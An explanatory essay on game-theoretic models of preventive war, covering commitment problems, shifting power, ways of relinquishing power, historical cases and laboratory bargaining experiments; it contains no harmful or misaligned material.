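# Does Giving Up Power Prevent Catastrophic Conflict When the Balance of Power Is Shifting?

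## What does it mean to relinquish power, and why might it prevent a war?

A party relinquishes power when it destroys, hands over, shares or restricts part of its own ability to get its way by force. A "party" is any actor that can bargain or fight, such as a state, a government, a rebel group or a ruling elite. Political scientists and game theorists have studied relinquishing power as a possible remedy for preventive war, which a party starts now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later. The danger arises when both sides expect one of them (the rising party) to gain power relative to the other (the declining party). The rising party would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong.

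Germany and Russia were in roughly this position before the First World War. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, thought that time was against his country. At a meeting with the Kaiser recorded in *The War Council* (1912), from the collection German History in Documents and Images (GHDI), he called a war inevitable, "the sooner, the better". He argued that the army's situation would keep getting worse because Germany had too little money to arm as fast as its opponents. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, adds that he urged Gottlieb von Jagow, the head of the foreign ministry, to seize any opportunity for war if Germany wanted a chance of winning.

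Russia had good reason to calm Germany's fear of decline. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) suggests that Russian leaders might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, where their policy threatened Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. He thinks the promise would not have been worth making because it was obviously unenforceable, since a stronger Russia would have pressed its advantage anyway. He doubts that fear of decline alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way over Serbia, though the fear made them more willing to risk war.

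If Russia's promise was worthless, would giving up some of its strength have helped? In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks more generally why a rising state does not offer part of its future power today when everyone can see that a shift in power may bring a ruinous war. The same question arises between governments and rebels, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises it for a United States that might use AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all others and keep doing so. We need to know when giving up power removes the danger, and when it only makes the giver weaker or the recipient more tempted to attack.

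### Why war is wasteful

Many historians hold that most wars were wanted, meaning that the leaders who began them thought the likely gains outweighed the losses. Fearon replies that this explains less than it seems to, because a war ends in some division of land, money or influence, and the parties could have avoided the losses of fighting by agreeing on that same division beforehand. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this the inefficiency puzzle of war.

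Suppose two parties, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, B has a 40% chance, and each loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A can therefore expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. These add up to 0.8, which is 0.2 less than the territory is worth. That 0.2 is the bargaining surplus, the amount the two sides together save by not fighting. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves B with more than 0.3, so both sides prefer it to war. If A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, for example, each is 0.1 better off than it could expect to be after a war.

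If A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides c(A) and c(B), both would accept any deal that gives A a share between p − c(A) and p + c(B). This bargaining range is c(A) + c(B) wide, and it moves up as A becomes more powerful. If each side's cost is 0.1 and A's chance of winning rises to 80%, the range moves to 0.7–0.9. A deal acceptable to both sides still exists, but its terms are worse for B.

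Two parties can still avoid war when one is unhappy with the existing border. Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, works through a case where one party holds more than its power would support. Suppose A holds 0.8 of the territory and B holds 0.2. B would rather fight, since war is worth 0.3 to it. But A expects only 0.5 from war, so it would much rather give up a little over 0.1 of the territory, which is enough for B to prefer peace. The two can never both prefer war to the same border, because A's share would have to be both below 0.5 and above 0.7. Even if A is certain to win, war still costs it 0.1, so B may be able to keep up to 0.1 of the territory.

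Fearon's argument assumes that the parties do not like all-or-nothing gambles and that they can divide the prize. The second assumption is open to dispute, since a throne, for example, is hard to divide. But one party can often compensate the other with money or concessions elsewhere, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. A and B could also hold a lottery with odds of 60 to 40 and avoid the losses of war. Powell concludes that the problem with an indivisible prize is keeping the agreement, since the loser of the lottery may refuse to hand the prize over.

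Two other assumptions matter more for real cases. The example assumes that peace is free, but parties that deter each other must pay for armies. If those armies cost more than 0.2 in total, and a war would end the need for them, the surplus disappears. The example also treats each party as one person who bears all the costs of war. Fearon thinks a very important cause of actual wars is that leaders enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. He sets this cause aside only to see whether war could happen without it.

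### Threats, promises and the future

How the parties split the surplus depends on how they bargain. In the simplest version, A makes one offer, and B accepts it or fights. B might announce that it will fight unless it gets 0.4. If A believes this, its best reply is to offer 0.4, which leaves it 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy. But B's threat is not credible, because if A offered 0.31, B would accept it rather than fight a war worth 0.3.

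Game theorists therefore use a stricter standard. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that remain sensible at every later step, including steps the parties never reach. In the example, B gets 0.3 and A gets 0.7, and the party that makes the offer receives the whole surplus. The standard rules out empty promises as well as empty threats, so Chadefaux uses it to study whether a rising party can bind itself.

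Promises concern later periods, so the models also discount future benefits. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of benefit that arrives one period later. With δ = 0.9, a share of 0.6 next year is worth 0.54 now, and a share of 0.6 every year forever, starting today, is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. The closer δ is to 1, the more a party cares about the terms it will have to accept after power has shifted.

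### Why parties miss a deal that both would prefer

Fearon finds two convincing answers to his puzzle. One is that a party has private information about its own strength or determination and a reason to misstate it. If A and B each felt certain of victory in the example, each would value war at 0.9, and no division of a prize worth 1 could satisfy both. Something like this happened before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence about both armies. But it could not share what it knew, because the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts and explaining its plans would have spoiled them.

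The other answer is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. This can happen even when both sides know everything about each other. Germany could expect a stronger Russia to demand more without suspecting the Tsar of secretly wanting conquest.

Scholars dispute whether private information or commitment problems matter more. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, favors commitment problems. He notes that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or longer, by which time the fighters usually know each other's abilities well, and that Britain went to war in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. He acknowledges that his preference is a research bet that no theorem supports; private information may well start wars that a commitment problem then prolongs. Neither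 explanation predicts particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance decides whether a given dispute ends in fighting. Fearon concedes that private information and the lack of an enforcer are always present in world politics. His models can still identify what raises the danger, such as a large shift in power or a low cost of war.

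Giving up power could address either cause. It can reduce what a party is able to do, which eases the commitment problem because a state that has disbanded its army cannot use it to enforce new demands, even if it wants to. It can also show what a party wants, but only if it is a costly signal, meaning an act that a party with bad intentions would not find worthwhile. A government that plans an invasion, for example, has little reason to scrap the tanks it would need. Some acts do a little of both. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered troops back ten kilometres along the whole German border. This made a surprise attack harder to launch and signalled that France did not intend one, but Germany declared war on France four days later.

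### Four ways to give up power

The plainest way to relinquish power is to destroy a capability. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. A state can also give up a capability alone, by abandoning a weapons programme before it produces any weapons.

A party can also transfer power to its rival. In eighteenth-century Europe, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains. Fearon interprets this practice, known as compensation, as a way to remove the other states' motive for preventive war. Chadefaux cites the 1772 partition of Poland as an example, though the territory in that case came from Poland rather than from one of the rivals.

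A can reduce its advantage over B by destroying some of its own forces or by transferring them to B, and a transfer requires giving up fewer. Suppose A has six divisions and B has four, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total, so A's chance is 60%. A can lower this to 50% by scrapping two divisions, which leaves four against four, or by handing one to B, which leaves five against five. A keeps more divisions with a transfer, but B gains a larger army, which it may use against A or somebody else. Both methods move the bargaining range from 0.5–0.7 to 0.4–0.6, so besides losing divisions, A must expect worse terms in whatever the two negotiate next.

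A party that shares decisions keeps its resources but gives the other party a say over them. In the 1950s, France, West Germany and four neighbours pooled their coal and steel, the raw materials of an arms industry, under a common authority. Within a state, a ruler can share decisions by agreeing to a parliament or extending the vote. Power sharing, in the strict sense, is a deal that divides benefits and also shifts power, so that breaking the deal would hurt whoever broke it. A ministerial post with a salary but no influence over soldiers or money would not qualify.

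Finally, a party can bind itself by letting an institution or an outsider restrict how it uses its power. Governments do this when they let an independent central bank set interest rates, so that they cannot break a promise of low inflation before an election. In security, the equivalents are demilitarised zones and guarantees by a third state. Chadefaux counts the demilitarised Rhineland of 1919 among his examples of bargaining over power, but Germany accepted it as a defeated country, and a restriction imposed by victors is weak evidence of what a party would give up freely.

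The rising party is the obvious candidate to give up power, because the declining party fears its future strength. An established government can be a rising party relative to the rebels it faces now if a crisis has weakened it for a year or two and it expects to recover. The declining party can give up power too. It might pull back forces that threaten its rival, or surrender a position it could not hold for long in exchange for better terms while it still has something to offer.

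### What counts as catastrophic

Catastrophic conflict means a war between great powers, mass killing, or the elimination of a party. The models mostly deal with elimination. Powell, for example, treats war as a costly lottery that eliminates one state or the other. Much of the evidence on giving up power comes from smaller contests, and it applies to catastrophic conflict only to the extent that the same incentives operate in both.

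A more destructive war ought to make a deal easier to find. If the war between A and B cost each of them 0.5 instead of 0.1, A could expect 0.1 from fighting and B −0.1. B would rather surrender everything than fight, and any division that gave A more than 0.1 would be better than war for both. Slantchev acknowledges that this kind of model has trouble accounting for the extreme destruction of many real wars. Ignorance of the costs is not a sufficient explanation. Moltke (1914), in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, told the German chancellor on 29 July 1914 that the coming war would destroy "almost all of European civilization" for decades. In the same letter he warned that Germany's military situation was getting worse by the day while its neighbours prepared, and he pressed for a quick answer on whether those neighbours meant to fight.

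## Why can an expected shift in power make a party fight now?

Moltke expected a ruinous war and still thought that waiting would be worse. A party can reach that conclusion without misjudging its losses from a war or its chances of winning, as a two-period example shows.

### A war that both sides would rather avoid

A rising party, R, and a declining party, D, divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and neither discounts the future. Each year R proposes a division, and D accepts it or goes to war. A war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. R's chance of winning is 0.3 this year and will be 0.8 next year, and both sides know it.

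Next year, D's chance of winning a war will be 0.2, so a war will be worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to D. R will offer 0.1, D will accept it, and R will keep 0.9.

This year D has a 0.7 chance of winning prizes worth 2 in total, so fighting gives it 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If D keeps the peace, it gets at most 1 this year, even if R hands over the entire prize, and only 0.1 next year. That total of 1.1 is less than 1.3, so D attacks.

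R can expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from this war. War therefore leaves the two sides with a total of 1.8, whereas peace would give them 2. If D received everything this year and 0.4 next year, it would have 1.4 and R would have 0.6, so each would get 0.1 more than it could expect from war. R would agree to this today, but next year it could cut D's share from 0.4 to 0.1, and D could do no better than accept.

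Fearon stresses that the declining party, D, attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it fears an invasion next year. He points to the Gulf War of 1991. In his view, the United States fought to stop Iraq from gaining bargaining leverage through its control of oil. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia.

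He adds that the declining party has its own commitment problem. If D could bind itself to fight next year unless it got 0.3, R would concede that much, since a war would leave R with only 0.7 anyway. Peace would then be worth as much to D as war. But D cannot make the threat credible, because next year it would accept 0.1 rather than fight.

The war also depends on how much R can pay today. D would need 1.2 this year to make up for next year's poor terms, but R has only 1 to give. Powell notes in his survey of shifting power that outside money, from capital markets or foreign aid, could ease the problem. Here a loan of a little over 0.2 would be enough, and R could repay it out of next year's 0.9. War is also more likely in his model when times are hard, because there is less to hand over.

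### How large the shift must be

Let p be R's chance of winning this year, q its chance next year, and c each side's cost of war. D gets 2(1 − p) − c by fighting now and at most 1 + (1 − q) − c by keeping the peace. The costs cancel, so D fights now if q is greater than 2p. If p is 0.3, for example, D attacks when q is above 0.6. R could prevent the attack by keeping q at 0.6, if it had some way to make that limit last. If R has an even chance this year, no shift is large enough to make D fight, because q cannot exceed 1.

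The factor of 2 comes from the number of years. If there were three years, and R's chance stayed at q after the first, D would fight when q exceeded 1.5p. With eleven years, the threshold would be 1.1p. A smaller shift is enough to make D fight when there are more years ahead, because this year's prize can compensate D for less of what it will lose.

The rule also depends on R making the offers. Suppose D, rather than R, made them next year. R could expect 0.7 from a war, so D could offer it 0.7 and keep 0.3. Peace would then be worth up to 1.3 to D, the same as it expects from fighting, and the two could avoid war.

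Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, derives a condition that holds whoever makes the offers. It uses what game theorists call a minmax payoff, the most a party can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the example this is simply what the party expects from war. Write M for this amount and B for the value of everything there is to divide, now and later. Some fighting is then certain if

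δM(R, next year) − M(R, this year) > B − [M(R, this year) + M(D, this year)].

The left side is the growth in what R can secure by force, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. Power shifts too fast for peace when the left side is larger. In the example, R can secure 0.5 this year and 0.7 next year, a shift of 0.2, and the surplus is also 0.2. The two are equal, so the condition narrowly fails, and D attacks only because R would take the whole surplus next year. If R's later chance were 0.9 instead of 0.8, the shift would be 0.3, and D would attack even if it made every offer.

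In that last case, D can get 1.3 by force this year, and R can get 0.8 by force next year. A peaceful settlement has to give each of them at least that much, or 2.1 in total, but there is only 2 to divide.

Many games have both peaceful and violent equilibria, which doesn't explain why the parties would end up in a violent one. Powell's condition is more useful because it rules out every peaceful equilibrium. It cannot hold when power is constant, because the left side is then zero or negative and the surplus is never less than zero. One party can therefore be far stronger than the other without either having a reason for preventive war, so long as nobody expects the gap to change. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so war can still occur when it fails, as the original example shows.

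Powell finds the same mechanism in models of quite different conflicts. In one by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a government of the poor wants to dissuade the rich from a coup during a recession, when the rich have the least to lose from one. The government can cut this year's tax on the rich to zero, but the recession will probably be over next year, and the government will raise taxes again once the threat of a coup is gone. The rich therefore stage a coup while they can. In Fearon's model of secession, rebels fight a temporarily weak government for the same reason.

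The shift can also take place within one of the parties. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell considers a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in office after a victory than after a settlement. Suppose the faction has a 90% chance of staying in office after a victory and a 50% chance after a settlement, the country has a 60% chance of winning the war, and whichever faction is out of office gets a fifth of the country's resources. Under his formula, no settlement is acceptable to both the ruling faction and the foreign state if the war would destroy less than about 22% of the resources at stake. The two factions together would be better off with a settlement, but the rival faction cannot credibly promise to be generous once it holds office.

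### Does a more destructive war deter the attack?

If the cost of war rises from 0.1 to 0.2 for each side, D gets 1.2 by fighting now and 1 by keeping the peace. It still attacks, and it gains 0.2 by doing so, the same as before. A higher cost makes fighting less attractive this year, but it also weakens D's position next year, because R can offer less and know that D will accept. The two effects cancel until D's share next year reaches zero. Beyond that point, a higher cost only reduces what D gets by fighting now, and D stops wanting to attack once the war would cost it more than 0.4.

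In Fearon's version, which has no final period, D attacks if δq − p is greater than c(1 − δ)². With δ = 0.9, the cost c is multiplied by only 0.01, so a war that cost D a full year's prize would raise the shift needed for D to attack by only about one percentage point. The effect is small because D bears the cost once but keeps the winnings indefinitely.

But war often does lasting damage, so Powell also considers wars that destroy a share d of all future benefits. In the two-year example, fighting now gives D 1.4(1 − d), while peace gives it 1 + 0.2(1 − d). D attacks only if d is below one sixth. The losses from fighting now and fighting later no longer cancel, because a war this year would damage two years' prizes and a war next year would damage only one.

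The one-sixth threshold is low, but it applies to a future of only two years. The same shift from 0.3 to 0.8 gives very different thresholds when R's advantage lasts. Each figure below is the share of benefits that a war must destroy before D could prefer peace.

| Future | R makes every offer | D makes every offer |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, no discounting | 17% | 9% |
| No final year, δ = 0.9 | 81% | 30% |

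When R sets the terms of an endless peace, D will fight even a war that destroys three quarters of everything. D's 70% chance of winning what is left is worth 1.75, compared with 1.45 from one good year followed by R's terms forever. This partly answers the puzzle in Moltke's letter. A leader can foresee enormous destruction and still prefer war if he expects a bad peace to last long enough.

For very patient parties (the right-hand column), Powell's condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in R's chance of winning and d is the share of all future benefits that war destroys. Since Δ cannot exceed 1, the condition fails whenever war would destroy more than half of those benefits. Such a war can still happen, but only if R would keep too much of the surplus for itself.

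So far the loser of a war has received nothing, but a ruler who expects execution, or a people that expects a massacre, will consider elimination much worse than that. If D could survive as a weak party on poor terms, fear of elimination is a strong reason to accept them. If D thinks R will destroy it next year whatever it does, the same fear pushes it to fight now. Suppose R would win this year with a chance of 0.9 and would certainly eliminate D next year. Fighting now gives D a 10% chance of escape. With the original cost of 0.1, D fights if it regards elimination as more than nine times as bad as a year's prize is good.

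If D is willing to accept almost anything, R would normally leave it alive to avoid the losses of a war. R might still destroy D if killing a helpless opponent involved very small losses, or if guarding against D's recovery were very expensive. Powell illustrates the expense of standing guard with a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely would drive the country to war or dictatorship. He wondered whether the United States might have a duty to start the war at the best moment.

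The example also assumes that the winner of a war keeps the prize for good. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) objects that the standard account does not specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem. If D wins but R survives and keeps growing, D will face the same choice again in a few years, having already suffered the losses of one war. France was on the winning side in 1918 and faced a rearmed Germany within two decades. A preventive war therefore makes sense only if D can expect victory to stop R's rise, or delay it long enough to justify the losses.

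### Striking first and giving ground

A shift in power can threaten peace even when neither party is growing. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, they cannot rely on one. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because a dead man cannot retaliate.

Powell shows that a first-strike advantage also creates a shift in power. Suppose that a party's chance of winning is higher by f if it strikes first and lower by f if the other side does. A party that negotiates gives the other side an opportunity to strike first, and if the other side does, the party's chance of winning is 2f lower than if it had struck. For very patient parties, war is certain if 2f(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If two otherwise equal parties each have a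 60% chance of winning when they attack first, 2f is 0.2, and they will fight if war destroys less than one sixth of the benefits.

Fearon doubts that this happens often in such a pure form. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage more plausibly narrows the range of deals that both sides would keep, which leaves less room for other disagreements. If war costs each side 0.1 and attacking first raises the chance of winning by 0.1 compared with defending, half of the bargaining range disappears. An advantage above 0.2 would remove all of it. If attacking only lowers the costs of fighting, without raising the chance of winning, the range narrows but does not vanish.

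A concession can also shift power if the thing conceded has military value, as in Powell's examples of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. Fearon found in a later model that a party may give up such territory even though it will be weaker when the next demand comes. If each piece of land changes the balance only slightly, the weaker side gives up piece after piece and the two never fight.

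War becomes possible when one piece of land contains a mountain pass or a river line, so that giving it up makes the balance of power jump. The size of jump needed again depends on who makes the offers. If the party demanding land makes them, Powell finds that any jump can lead to war between very patient parties. If the party giving up land makes them, it can keep some of the surplus to offset its loss of power, so war requires a jump of at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of all benefits that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of all benefits, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points.

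### Can slow growth cause a war?

Most countries do not go from a 30% to an 80% chance of winning a war within a year. Powell suspects that differences in economic growth are too small to cause war through this mechanism, although he admits that realistic numbers are very hard to find for such simple models. He also points out in his survey that a party that suddenly loses resources can spend a larger share of what remains on arms, so its power would fall more slowly than its income.

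In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017), Colin Krainin showed that a slow shift can also cause war if it persists. Suppose R's chance of winning rises by five percentage points a year, from 0.3 to 0.8 over ten years, and a war would destroy a fifth of all benefits. No single year's shift comes close to meeting Powell's condition. But with δ = 0.98, all present and future prizes are worth 50, and D can secure 0.7 × 0.8 × 50 = 28 of that by fighting now. In ten years, R will be able to secure 32 by fighting then, which is worth about 26 today. These amounts add up to about 54, more than the 50 available, so no peaceful path can satisfy both, whoever makes the offers.

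This does not establish when the war will start, since D might take several good years before attacking. The result also requires a lot of patience. With δ = 0.9, what R can secure in ten years is worth so little today that the two claims add up to well under the total. A head of government who expects to leave office in four years may care even less about year ten. A slow decline also gives D time to find allies or to hope that R runs into trouble, and the example includes neither possibility.

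### When the rising party chooses to rise

In the models so far, the shift in power is something that happens to the parties. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro start from the observation that large, fast shifts usually result from a decision to arm. Kocher illustrates this in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* with Japan and West Germany, whose economies grew faster than the American economy in the 1980s. Neither built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never considered them a threat to its security. Iran was not catching up with the United States economically, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would change the relationship between the two countries.

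Weapons take time to build, and a declining party that sees the work begin can attack before they are ready. Suppose that in the original example R's chance of winning is 0.3 this year, and that next year it will be 0.8 if R arms now and 0.3 if it does not. If R does not arm, there is peace, and D gets 1.3 and R gets 0.7. If R arms openly, D attacks at once, and R gets 0.5 minus the price of the weapons. R therefore does not arm, and there is no war. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of attack deters any build-up that the other side can fully observe, so the commitment problem does not arise in these cases.

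The result changes if R can arm in secret. If D suspects nothing, it accepts 0.7 this year, and an R that secretly arms gets 0.3 now and 0.9 next year instead of 0.4. Arming is therefore worthwhile for R if the weapons cost less than 0.5. D can work this out, so it has reason to suspect even an R that has not armed. If D thinks there is a 40% chance of a secret programme, it will want 0.9 this year to keep the peace. An innocent R would then get 0.1 now and 0.4 next year, no more than it expects from war. If D is any more suspicious, an innocent R will not concede enough to keep the peace, and D will attack even though R never armed.

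Debs and Monteiro explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 this way. The Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme. The political scientist David Lake, quoted in the discussion below Kocher's post, objects that there was no real uncertainty, since everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. Another commenter makes the opposite objection, that an Iraqi source had told American leaders there were no such weapons. Lake's point counts against a model in which leaders weigh the odds correctly. It is a weaker objection to the broader claim that hidden arming is dangerous, because the administration could hardly have remained so convinced if everyone could have seen what Iraq was doing.

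Kocher concludes that the classic commitment problem cannot explain preventive war. He expected the United States to be able to deter China from building a navy with global reach, because such a navy would be visible for decades before it was ready. China has since openly put new aircraft carriers into service. The threat of attack deters an open build-up only if the other side would carry it out, and a war with a nuclear-armed state over a few more ships would do far more harm than it could prevent. Kocher's conclusion is also too broad, because the rising party does not choose every shift. A government can regain its strength because a recession ends or a foreign state stops supplying the rebels, and the rebels cannot prevent either by threatening the government.

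## Do people and states fight over expected shifts in power?

Historians can rarely compare two disputes that differ only in how fast power is shifting, but experimenters can create such disputes in a laboratory by paying people to bargain and changing one rule at a time.

### Bargaining for money

The political scientist Kai Quek used this method in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) to separate Fearon's two explanations for war. He had people bargain with and without a commitment problem, and with and without private information. The commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference. This favors Powell's emphasis on commitment problems, but private information may have had little effect because people already had a strong reason to fight. It could still matter when power is stable.

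In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had 470 students in Nanjing each play 20 rounds of a game much like the two-year example. In each round, a rising player and a declining player divide 10 tokens in the first stage and another 10 in the second. The rising player makes both offers, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight ends the round, costs each player 5 tokens, and gives the winner all 20, including any already divided. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage and a 30% chance in the second.

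Fighting at once is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage. It has no reason to offer more in the second, when a fight would be worth only 1 token to the declining player. The declining player should therefore always fight in the first stage. If its initial chance of winning is 70%, fighting is worth only 9 tokens, and the rising player can offer enough to prevent a fight. It can also do so if the rules make its second offer binding, because it can then promise a total of 11.

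The table gives the share of rounds in which the declining player fought in the first stage.

| Version of the game | Students | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 100% | 56.6% |
| Declining player starts with a 70% chance | 80 | 0% | 41.0% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | 70 | 0% | 44.3% |
| Players chat before each round | 80 | 100% | 28.9% |
| Same opponent in all 20 rounds | 80 | 100% | 37.4% |
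| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 40 | 0% | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | 40 | 100% | 71.8% |

The students fought less when the shift in power was smaller and when offers were binding, as the theory predicts. But they fought much less than predicted where war should have been certain, and much more than predicted where peace should have been certain.

The rising players seem to have understood their position. In the baseline game, they offered all 10 tokens in just over half of the rounds. If the declining player accepted, the rising player offered about half a token on average in the second stage. Rising players could also announce their second offer in advance, but the announcements had no measurable effect on whether the declining player fought, apparently because the students in that role put little trust in a promise that could not be enforced.

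The declining players' behavior is harder to explain. Even when they received the full 10 tokens, they fought only 47% of the time, although fighting was worth 11 on average. Abbink and colleagues suggest that some preferred a guaranteed 10 tokens to a gamble, or accepted 10 out of 20 as a fair split. Fairness is probably not the whole explanation, because in the version where fighting cost less, a fight was worth 15 tokens and 65% of the declining players fought even after a full offer.

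Some of the fighting in the 70% version came from rising players who offered too little. About half of their first offers were below the necessary 9 tokens, and more than half of those led to a fight. But a quarter of the offers that were high enough also led to a fight, even though fighting was worth less than accepting.

Of these tests, the binding offer is the closest to a rising party limiting its own future power, and it worked less well than theory predicted. In 42% of cases, the rising player bound itself to offer a total of less than 11 tokens, and 60% of those offers led to a fight. Even when it offered at least 11, 32% of offers led to a fight. In theory, the ability to bind itself should have raised the rising player's average result from −1 token to 9. In practice, the rising player earned 3.6, compared with 3.7 in the baseline, and the declining player got all the benefit.

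Chatting helped the rising player more, raising its earnings to 6.4 without reducing the declining player's. The students often used the chat to agree on an even split, either 10 tokens followed by none, or 5 in each stage. A first offer of 5 led to a fight 66% of the time without a chat and 31% of the time with one. The rising player could still have broken its word after the first stage, so some students must have relied on promises that the theory treats as worthless.

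Fighting almost disappeared in the later rounds when its cost was raised to 9 tokens per player, so that a fight destroyed 18 of the 20 tokens at stake. Unlike in the earlier two-year example, the declining player already expects nothing in the second stage, so a higher cost lowers only the payoff from fighting. Abbink and colleagues point out the awkward implication that states can most easily raise the cost of war by building more destructive weapons.

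### How the future changes behavior

Playing the same opponent repeatedly reduced fighting in Nanjing, but Abbink and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Dustin Tingley in which players fought more when they had more reason to care about later periods. The two results are compatible because the games differed. In Nanjing, the whole game started again each round, so a declining player could punish a rising player who had been greedy. In Tingley's game, a longer future also meant that the player losing strength would have to accept poor terms for longer.

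The value of what the parties will share later also matters. In *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) had 296 students at Shandong University play in fixed pairs for 21 periods. One player's strength rose steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 while the other's fell from 0.8 to 0.2. The two shared each period's money equally unless one challenged. A challenge destroyed a tenth of the money, divided the rest according to strength, and cost the challenger a further 1% of the original sum.

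A selfish player should challenge whenever it is strong enough to profit, so each pair should fight in 16 of the 21 periods (76%), whether the sums are growing or shrinking. But the pairs fought in 74% of periods when the sums were shrinking, 68% when they were constant and 58% when they were growing. In the first period, 83% of the initially stronger players challenged if the sums were going to shrink, compared with 56% if they were going to grow.

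Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to players' reluctance to destroy wealth and their hope that opponents will return their restraint. A declining player with good prospects gives up little by holding back early, when the sums are small, and gains more if its opponent does the same later. The experiment is not a direct test of preventive war, because a challenge affects only the current period and does not stop the other player's rise. But it suggests that a declining party considers how much there will be to share as well as how large its share will be.

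In March 2026, Dong and Huang (2026) registered a further experiment in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, with a target of 360 students. It adds economic integration, which gives the players more to divide but makes the rising player stronger faster. The declining player can also pay 2 points for a sanction that raises its later chance of winning, from 30% to 70% at the highest level of integration. Dong and Huang predict that moderate integration will cause fighting, while deep integration will be peaceful because the threat of sanctions is strong and war is expensive. The plan contains no results.

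Losing a few tokens is very different from losing a war, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. Students who disliked gambling could keep a certain gain by accepting an offer. A leader who expects decline faces a choice between losses, and Levy's *Preventive War* cites evidence that people take more risks when facing such a choice. Leaders might therefore fight more readily than the students did. But the students fought much less when fighting became very destructive, which suggests that leaders might fight less readily than the students did, at least in wars between nuclear powers.

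### Measuring what leaders expected

Statistical studies of real wars avoid the problem of small stakes, but they have trouble measuring what causes preventive war, which is a leader's expectation about how the balance of power will change. Most data describe only the current balance. They don't show whether a state that has just doubled its army will keep growing, or whether a state with a small army is about to modernize it.

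Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson tried to close this gap in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They built a statistical model to estimate future power and used its estimates to stand in for leaders' expectations. They found that when one state in a pair has a rising expected future chance of winning a war, the other becomes more likely to start a war against it, as the theory predicts. But a model's forecast is only a substitute for a leader's beliefs, and the two can differ widely, as they did over Iraq.

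The cost of borrowing also seems to matter. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) extended an earlier study of pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992 and presented evidence that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. This fits the earlier example, in which a loan would have let the rising party buy off the declining one. The paper's model also implies that an unlikely but extreme shift in power is more dangerous than a likely but moderate one.

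The usual data on state power miss extreme shifts. Many statistical studies rely on the Correlates of War project, which tracks states' military, economic and demographic strength. Levy argues that such figures capture gradual growth well but not sudden changes, such as the completion of the Trans-Siberian railway, which worried Japan before it attacked Russia in 1904. They also miss the Iraqi nuclear program and the 1955 Czech arms sales to Egypt, which alarmed Israel. If sudden changes like these frighten a declining party more than gradual growth does, studies that use these data will tend to understate their effect.

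### Who starts great wars?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought preventive motives played a large part in wars between the great powers. Levy also finds them in many decisions for war over nearly three thousand years. But he cannot think of any war for which a preventive motive was sufficient, and he prefers to treat prevention as one motive among several rather than as a type of war. Any count of preventive wars therefore depends on how important the motive must be for a war to be included.

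Dan Reiter finds that pre-emptive wars, in which a state strikes first because it expects an attack very soon, are very rare. That agrees with Fearon's doubt that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. It does not contradict Taylor or Levy, because a state can have a strong preventive motive even when nobody is about to attack it.

A. F. K. Organski, an early theorist of shifts in power, poses a more serious challenge to the standard models, which predict that a rising party will keep the peace until it is stronger. He associated the major wars of recent history with rising challengers and observed that the weaker side started them "almost without exception" (quoted in Monteiro and Debs, 2018, *An Economic Theory of War*).

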